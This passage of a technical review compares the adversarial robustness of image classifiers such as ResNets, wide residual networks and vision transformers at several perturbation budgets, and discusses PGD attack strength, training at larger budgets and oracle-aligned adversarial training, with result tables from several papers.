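| ResNet-50 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| WRN-101-2 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
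| Redesigned WRN-101-2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Every network loses about 5 to 7 points for each additional 1/255 of perturbation, both inside and outside the training budget. The ordinary ResNet-50 loses accuracy more slowly above 4/255 than just below it, probably because it has few robust images left to lose. It would rank best in the table by points lost alone, although it is the least accurate network at every budget.

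### Does accuracy at the training budget predict retention?

A larger network usually also has higher accuracy at the training budget, so its higher retention might come from that accuracy rather than its size. Seven networks are too few to separate the two effects. Peng and colleagues also trained 24 networks with 1 to 127 million parameters using Fast-AT, a low-compute form of adversarial training that uses one attack step per image and only 15 epochs. They attacked these networks with 10-step PGD at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

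Two of the 24 runs failed. SqueezeNet ended at 0.1% accuracy on clean images, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, and ShuffleNet classified 50.0% of clean images correctly but only 0.01% of those attacked at 2/255. The other networks include several families with more than one size, and each cell in the next table gives the value for the smallest member, then the largest.

| Family | Parameters, in millions | Accuracy at 4/255, % | Accuracy at 8/255, % | Points lost | Retention, % |
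|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to 152 | 12 to 60 | 24.6 to 35.9 | 10.0 to 15.9 | 14.7 to 20.0 | 40.4 to 44.3 |
| WRN-50-2 to WRN-101-2 | 69 to 127 | 34.1 to 36.2 | 15.4 to 16.1 | 18.7 to 20.1 | 45.1 to 44.5 |
| DenseNet-121 to 161 | 8 to 29 | 28.7 to 35.4 | 12.2 to 15.8 | 16.5 to 19.6 | 42.6 to 44.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 to B5 | 5 to 30 | 26.9 to 33.3 | 10.9 to 14.5 | 16.0 to 18.7 | 40.6 to 43.7 |
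| RegNetX, 3.2GF to 8GF | 15 to 40 | 33.9 to 36.9 | 15.4 to 17.2 | 18.5 to 19.7 | 45.4 to 46.7 |
| RegNetY, 3.2GF to 8GF | 19 to 39 | 34.8 to 40.2 | 15.5 to 19.2 | 19.3 to 20.9 | 44.5 to 47.8 |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 to WRN-101-2 | 26 to 104 | 39.7 to 43.8 | 19.0 to 22.5 | 20.7 to 21.3 | 47.8 to 51.4 |

In all seven families, the larger network loses more points between 4/255 and 8/255, so its lead shrinks. Retention is higher for the larger network in six of the seven. In the exception, the pair of wide networks, it falls by 0.6 points, about one standard error. Retention does not always rise with size within a family. ResNet-101 has a retention of 47.0%, higher than the larger ResNet-152.

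In two pairs of networks with similar accuracy at 4/255, the larger network did not have higher retention. WRN-50-2 has 69 million parameters, 34.1% accuracy and 45.1% retention, while RegNetX-3.2GF has 15 million parameters, 33.9% accuracy and 45.4% retention. WRN-101-2 has three times the parameters of RegNetX-8GF and about the same accuracy, but its retention is two points lower.

A straight-line fit to all the networks tells the same story. It leaves out the two failed runs and two networks, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, that Fast-AT trained poorly. Peng and colleagues attribute their low scores to differences in optimizer, learning rate and data augmentation. For the remaining 20, with both quantities in percent, the fit is

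$$\text{retention} \approx 27.6 + 0.50 \times (\text{accuracy at } 4/255)$$

Each extra point of accuracy at 4/255 goes with half a point more retention. A linear fit explains 83% of the variation (78% if Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are included), with a typical error of 1.3 points. Accuracy at 4/255 is the denominator of retention, so a network that scored too high there by luck would have too low a retention, and chance can't produce this pattern.

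Adding the number of parameters to the fit doesn't improve it. At equal accuracy, each doubling of size changes retention by −0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4. Size alone explains 45% of the variation, but only because the larger networks are also more accurate at 4/255.

The fit for one training recipe doesn't hold for another. For the seven networks in the first table, which had more thorough adversarial training, each point of accuracy at 4/255 goes with about 0.8 points of retention, and their fitted line is lower where the two ranges overlap. The redesigned ResNet-50 trained with Fast-AT and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained thoroughly both have 26 million parameters and score nearly the same at 4/255 (39.7% and 39.0%), but at 8/255 they score 19.0% and 15.8%. Some of the difference may come from the tests, because 10-step PGD is a weaker attack than 100-step PGD.

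Small design changes can also raise accuracy at one budget and lower it at another. Peng and colleagues tried several activation functions in a ResNet-50. With SiLU, it scored 34.1% at 4/255 and 14.7% at 8/255. With a version of SiLU that has a trainable parameter, it scored lower at 4/255 (33.8%) but higher at 8/255 (15.4%).

Testing above the training budget can also give early warning of a failing training run. In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues compared two of their best networks with the same number of parameters, one deeper and narrower than the other. The deeper network was 0.10 points better at 2/255 and 4/255 but 0.49 points worse at 8/255. They took this as a sign of unstable training, because making the network even deeper led to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists the one-step attack used in training but loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

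### The attack has to grow with the budget

PGD at a larger budget needs larger steps or more of them, because a colour value may have to cross its whole allowed range. With n steps of size α and a budget of ε, this requires

$$n\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$$

Ten steps of 1/255 can move a value by at most 10/255. That is enough at a budget of 4/255, where the allowed range is 8/255 wide. At a budget of 8/255 the range is 16/255 wide, so a value that starts at −6/255 can reach at most +4/255. The attack therefore cannot search the whole allowed set, which inflates both the accuracy at 8/255 and the retention.

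Even at the training budget, an attack can take too few steps to cross the full range of allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with 40 steps of 0.01 from a random start, which can move each pixel by at most 0.4 within a range 0.6 wide. Accuracy was 93.2%. With 100 steps of the same size it was 91.8%, and part of that drop may come from the longer reach.

Making the step a fixed fraction of the budget avoids the problem, and AutoAttack does this automatically. The main texts of *Robust Principles* and *RobArch* don't give a step size for PGD. The omission matters little for the 100-step scores, because even steps of 0.25/255 would cover the range at 8/255 in 100 steps, but it could matter for the 10-step scores. The Fast-AT results are therefore safest to read as a comparison between networks, since all of them were tested with the same attack.

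A retention figure shouldn't mix PGD and AutoAttack scores. ResNet-50 scores 34.96% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Dividing its PGD accuracy at 8/255 by that number gives a retention of 45%, compared with 41% using PGD alone. The test images probably differ too, since the AutoAttack scores seem to come from the usual 5,000 images, while PGD ran on 50,000.

At 4/255, the larger networks lead by somewhat more under AutoAttack than under PGD. WRN-101-2 leads ResNet-50 by 7.0 points under AutoAttack and 6.3 under PGD, and the larger network in the redesigned pair leads by 4.8 and 3.3. If the same happens at 8/255, the PGD scores understate the larger networks' lead there. Peng and colleagues report AutoAttack results on ImageNet only at 4/255, so their results can't test this.

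### Wide residual networks above 8/255 and billion-parameter models above 4/255

The networks that score best at the training budget have the least evidence of how they perform above it. On CIFAR-10, the sweep by Mądry and colleagues goes above 8/255 but doesn't vary network size. Bartoldson and colleagues varied network size but tested only at 8/255. On ImageNet, the AdvXL paper reports no l-infinity accuracy above 4/255 for ViT-H or ViT-g. Singh and colleagues' best result at 8/255 comes from networks that they fine-tuned at that budget, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy networks keep above their training budget.

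At ViT-g's 71.0% accuracy, both fitted lines predict a retention of about 64%, which would leave it with roughly 45% accuracy at 8/255. This is a guess, because it extrapolates from convolutional networks with 22% to 51% accuracy and uses an AutoAttack score in a formula based on PGD. A measured value 10 points higher or lower would not be surprising.

The two large transformers still need to be tested with AutoAttack at 8/255, and perhaps at 6/255 and 12/255, using the public weights at the same image resolution. ViT-g leads ViT-H by only 1.2 points at 4/255, so the lines predict that its retention is 0.6 to 0.9 points higher. With 5,000 images, the difference between the two retentions would have a standard error of up to 1.2 points, too large to detect a gap of that size. Using all 50,000 validation images would reduce the error to about 0.4 points, which would make the predicted difference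 barely detectable.

The eight network sizes that Bartoldson and colleagues trained would make a better experiment because they span a fifty-fold range and the data can stay fixed. Attacking them at 12/255 and 16/255 would give a robustness curve for each size and show whether size still adds nothing at equal accuracy. At those budgets, some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer show their original class, so part of the lost accuracy would be weak evidence about the networks.

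## Can training at a larger budget replace a larger model?

Training a smaller network at a larger budget can replace a larger model against attacks of that size, but the smaller network then loses accuracy at smaller budgets and on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, trained at 16/255, has 26.7% accuracy against attacks of size 16/255, compared with 23.7% for a WRN-34-10 with 46 million parameters, trained at 8/255. But the ResNet-18 is about 10 points less accurate at 8/255 and 20 points less accurate on clean images. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports these scores and introduces a training method that avoids most of the loss of accuracy.

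The question matters in practice because a larger model needs more computation for each prediction, while training the original model at a larger budget does not slow its predictions.

### Two robustness curves that cross

In ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues compared a ResNet-152 they trained at 4/255 with an older ResNet-152 that has noise-removing layers (feature denoising) and was trained at 16/255.

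| ResNet-152 | Clean, % | AutoAttack at 4/255, % | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 4/255 | 72.4 | 46.7 | lower |
| Trained at 16/255, with feature denoising | 67.0 | 41.0 | higher |

The result at 8/255 comes from a plotted curve, so the table shows only which network is more accurate at that budget. Both networks lose about 26 points of accuracy between clean images and 4/255. The network trained at 16/255 overtakes the other only because its accuracy falls more slowly beyond 4/255.

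The two networks also differ in architecture and training recipe. In the same benchmark, a better recipe alone raised a Swin-S's score by 6.9 points, more than the 5.7 points that separate these two networks at 4/255. The crossover is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the training budget.

### One architecture, several training budgets

Addepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18s allow a cleaner comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent under GAMA, a 100-step gradient attack. At 8/255, these networks' accuracy under GAMA is within about one percentage point of their accuracy under AutoAttack.

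| Training method | Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 30.8 | 15.8 |
| Standard adversarial training | 10/255 | 79.4 | 49.3 | 32.4 | 18.2 |
| Standard adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.9 | 46.7 | 37.0 | 26.7 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5 | 49.6 | 33.3 | 19.3 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3 | 35.6 | 20.2 | 10.1 |

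With standard adversarial training, the network trained at 16/255 is more accurate than the one trained at 8/255 only when the attack budget exceeds about 9/255. Raising the training budget slightly, to 10/255, loses little accuracy against small attacks and gains little against larger ones. With TRADES, the network trained at 16/255 does worse at every attack budget. A different weight on the TRADES penalty, which sets the balance between clean and attacked images, might have changed this, because the best weight may differ between the two training budgets.

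### Why training at a large budget can fail

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that adversarial training from random weights fails above some budget. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the training loss hardly fell at budgets above about 0.35. They saw the same problem on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. Since the loss stayed high even on the training images, the network was failing to learn rather than overfitting. Changing the architecture, optimizer or learning rate didn't fix the problem.

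One remedy was to train at a smaller budget first and then continue for five epochs at the larger one. Starting from weights trained only on clean images didn't work. On MNIST, a network trained at 0.3 had 15% accuracy against attacks of 0.4. Five more epochs at 0.4 raised this to 90%, and clean accuracy stayed at 98%. The CIFAR-10 results, measured against 200-step PGD, were weaker.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean, % | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
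|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so the last network is barely useful at 32/255 and has lost most of its clean accuracy.

To see why the starting point matters, Shaeiri and colleagues computed the loss at 200 points on the straight line between a network's initial and final weights. At small budgets, the loss along this line formed a simple bowl, which gradient descent can follow down. At a budget of 0.4 on MNIST it did not, so good weights may exist that training can't reach from a random start. When training started from weights already trained at 0.3, the loss was close to a bowl again.

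Training at a fixed 16/255 doesn't always fail. Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way, and it learned, though poorly. When they tested Shaeiri and colleagues' remedy, clean accuracy was higher (72.0% instead of 64.9%), but robust accuracy at 16/255 was lower (23.0% instead of 26.7%). The two groups used different networks and training recipes, and neither paper explains why their results differ.

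Training at a larger budget can also appear to work when it hasn't. Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network up to a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can beat guessing. The network scored 80% against the attack used in training, but between 14% and 20% against a stronger attack.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found a similar problem on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255. A ResNet-152 trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images scored 56.2% under 10 steps of PGD but 20.9% under 2,000. One trained only on attacked images scored 52.5% and 39.2%. They attribute this to batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. Clean and heavily attacked images have different averages, so one shared set fits neither. Keeping separate averages for the two kinds of image raised the first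 network's score under 2,000 steps to 38.3%. At 8/255, training on the mixture did not cause this problem.

### Oracle-aligned adversarial training

Some failures come from the training images rather than the optimization. At 16/255, the attack changes more of these images so much that their labels no longer fit, like the horse that came to look like a dog. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer. Oracle-aligned adversarial training, where the "oracle" is the label a person would give, lets the network be less sure about such images.

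The method raises the perturbation budget during training. For a target of 16/255, the budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of the epochs, then grows steadily to 16/255 in the last epoch. Up to 12/255, training resembles TRADES. The attack uses cross-entropy, and the training loss penalises differences between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images.

Beyond 12/255, the program alternates between two kinds of training step. The first kind deals with attacks that may change the true class. It makes an attack δ̂ at a budget of 16/255 or more and clips it to the current budget. The network's prediction for the clipped image then has to match a mixture:

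$$\text{target} = \alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, f(x+\hat\delta)$$

where f gives the predicted probabilities and α falls from 1 to 0.8. As an invented example, suppose the network gives the clean image a frog probability of 0.8 and a deer probability of 0.1, and gives the strongly attacked one 0.2 and 0.7. With α at 0.8, the target is 0.68 for frog and 0.22 for deer. The network must still answer "frog", but it may be less sure.

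The second kind of step uses attacks that should leave the class unchanged. The attack maximises

$$\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta,\, y) - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\, x+\delta)$$

LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing the values they produce inside a neural network. Subtracting it steers the attack towards changes that fool the classifier without altering what the picture seems to show. The comparison uses an averaged copy of the network being trained, and λ rises from 0 to 1. Here the target is the prediction for the clean image.

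The oracle-aligned method (OA) builds on AWP, which also shifts the network's weights in the worst direction before each update to make the result less sensitive to small changes. Training a ResNet-18 on one processor took 7 hours 16 minutes with OA and 7 hours 27 minutes with AWP. The next table compares the two methods under AutoAttack at every network size Addepalli and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 rows use AWP with extra training techniques.

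| Network | Parameters, in millions | Clean, AWP | Clean, OA | 8/255, AWP | 8/255, OA | 16/255, AWP | 16/255, OA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 11 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 49.9 | 50.9 | 19.2 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 21 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 19.7 | 22.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 46 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 23.1 | 26.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 11 | 59.9 | 61.7 | 25.5 | 26.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
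| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 46 | 62.7 | 65.7 | 29.6 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 12.0 |

Oracle-aligned training does better at both budgets for every network. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the gains are 2.3 to 3.5 points, far larger than the standard deviation of 0.18 points between training runs.

The two steps that give the method its name don't produce the gain at 16/255. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both but kept the rising budget, the ResNet-18's accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%, and its clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.2%. Fixing the budget at 16/255 as well lowered clean accuracy to 71.6%, so the gradual increase preserves about 5.5 points of clean accuracy. The two steps preserve another 3 while slightly reducing robustness.

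Whether that drawback is real depends on which attacks should count. At 16/255, gradient attacks sometimes succeed by changing an image so much that a person would also relabel it. Addepalli and colleagues therefore prefer to evaluate at that budget with Square and RayS, two gradient-free attacks whose changes don't resemble another class. Against the two combined, the three CIFAR-10 networks scored 29.6%, 30.8% and 35.3%, in order of size, compared with 27.2%, 27.7% and 30.9% for AWP. These attacks are also weaker than gradient attacks, so images keeping their class can't fully explain the higher scores.

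### Size against training budget

The CIFAR-10 rows allow a direct comparison of the two ways to gain accuracy.

| Change | Gain at 8/255, points | Gain at 16/255, points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18: AWP to oracle-aligned training | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| AWP: ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Both | 8.2 | 7.3 |

At 16/255, training at a larger budget gives almost three quarters of the gain from quadrupling the network, but at 8/255 it gives less than a sixth. The two gains roughly add up, so a developer with the resources to do both has no reason to pick only one.

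The WRN-34-10 trained for 200 epochs and the ResNet-18 for 110, so the difference between them may not come from size alone. ResNet-34 has twice the parameters of ResNet-18 but gained almost nothing at 16/255 under either method, so a small increase in size may not help much.

### Does a larger budget need a larger model?

Mądry and colleagues' argument about capacity suggests that size should help more when the training budget is larger, because a larger budget enlarges the boxes of allowed changes that the boundary has to separate. In the table above, going from ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 adds 3.9 points at 16/255 with AWP and 4.5 with oracle-aligned training. The 0.6-point difference is about what chance could produce, so these results give the idea little support.

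Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiment shows that larger models are still more robust at a training budget of 16/255. They trained residual networks of increasing depth on attacked images only and tested them with 2,000 steps of PGD at the same budget.

| Layers | Clean accuracy, % | Under 2,000-step PGD at 16/255, % |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1 | 42.2 |
| 200 | 63.5 | 43.8 |
| 338 | 65.4 | 44.6 |
| 518 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
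| 638 | 67.2 | 46.7 |

Robust accuracy rises by about 2 points per doubling of depth and shows no clear sign of levelling off. Ordinary training on clean images gained only 0.5 points from 152 to 338 layers, while adversarial training gained 2.4. (The paper's text gives 68.7% clean accuracy for the deepest network, but its table gives 67.2%.)

These scores look remarkably high for a budget four times the usual one because the attack picks one wrong class at random from ImageNet's 1,000 and succeeds only if the network predicts that class. Making a network classify a terrier as a teapot is much harder than making it predict another breed of dog, which is enough for an untargeted attack to succeed. The denoising ResNet-152 in ARES-Bench, trained at the same budget, kept only 41.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about the same as Xie and Yuille's plain ResNet-152 kept at 16/255 against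 random targets.

Xie and Yuille used random targets in training too, so their networks learned from weaker attacks than a 16/255 budget allows. They trained at only one budget, so showing that a larger budget needs a deeper network would require training the same series of depths at 4/255.

No amount of size helps once the classes themselves overlap. Shaeiri and colleagues work out a simple case with two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points with spread σ, whose centres are a distance D apart. If an attacker can move a point by up to ε in the l2 norm, the lowest possible error rate is

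$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-D+2\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With centres 4σ apart, the best classifier makes 2.3% errors on clean points and 16% when ε equals σ. At 2σ, half the distance between the centres, it can only guess. Real image classes are not round clouds, but the formula shows how a budget can be too large for every model, including one of unlimited size.

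### The cost in clean accuracy

On ImageNet, a larger network recovers part of the clean accuracy lost by training at a large budget. Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 scored 78.9% after ordinary training and 62.1% after adversarial training at 16/255, a loss of 16.8 points. At 338 layers the loss was about 14 points. Accuracy under ordinary training had almost stopped rising by that depth, so the loss at 638 layers was probably near 12 points.

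The CIFAR-10 evidence is less encouraging. Removing only the LPIPS term from oracle-aligned training makes the attacks stronger and the method more like standard training at 16/255. This lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points for the ResNet-18 and 1.9 for the WRN-34-10. Accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 rose by 1.3 points for the ResNet-18 and 0.3 for the WRN-34-10, so the network four times as large did not have a better trade-off. Addepalli and colleagues did not report standard training at 16/255 for the WRN-34-10, so their results don't show whether it would lose the 16 points that the ResNet-18 lost.

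### Large models since 2025

Work on ImageNet still mostly uses a budget of 4/255. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit with its own benchmark of robust classifiers, uses this budget for its attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares a ResNet-101, a ViT-B/16, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, all trained at 4/255, and takes 17 more networks from the RobustBench ranking at that budget.

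ΔCLIP is the clearest exception among large models. Its last training stage used 8/255, but its 60.0% score on ImageNet was measured at 4/255. Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned networks at 8/255, but those had fewer than 100 million parameters.

A direct test at the largest scale looks feasible, because Shaeiri and colleagues needed only five extra epochs to adapt a network to a larger budget. On ImageNet-1K, five epochs is 6.4 million images, as many as AdvXL used for its final training stage at 336 pixels. Someone could fine-tune AdvXL's ViT-H at 8/255 for five epochs and compare it with the unmodified ViT-g on clean images, at 4/255 and at 8/255. ViT-g's lead at 4/255 is small, so the fine-tuned ViT-H would probably be more robust at 8/255. It is harder to guess how many points the ViT-H would lose at 4/255 and on clean images.
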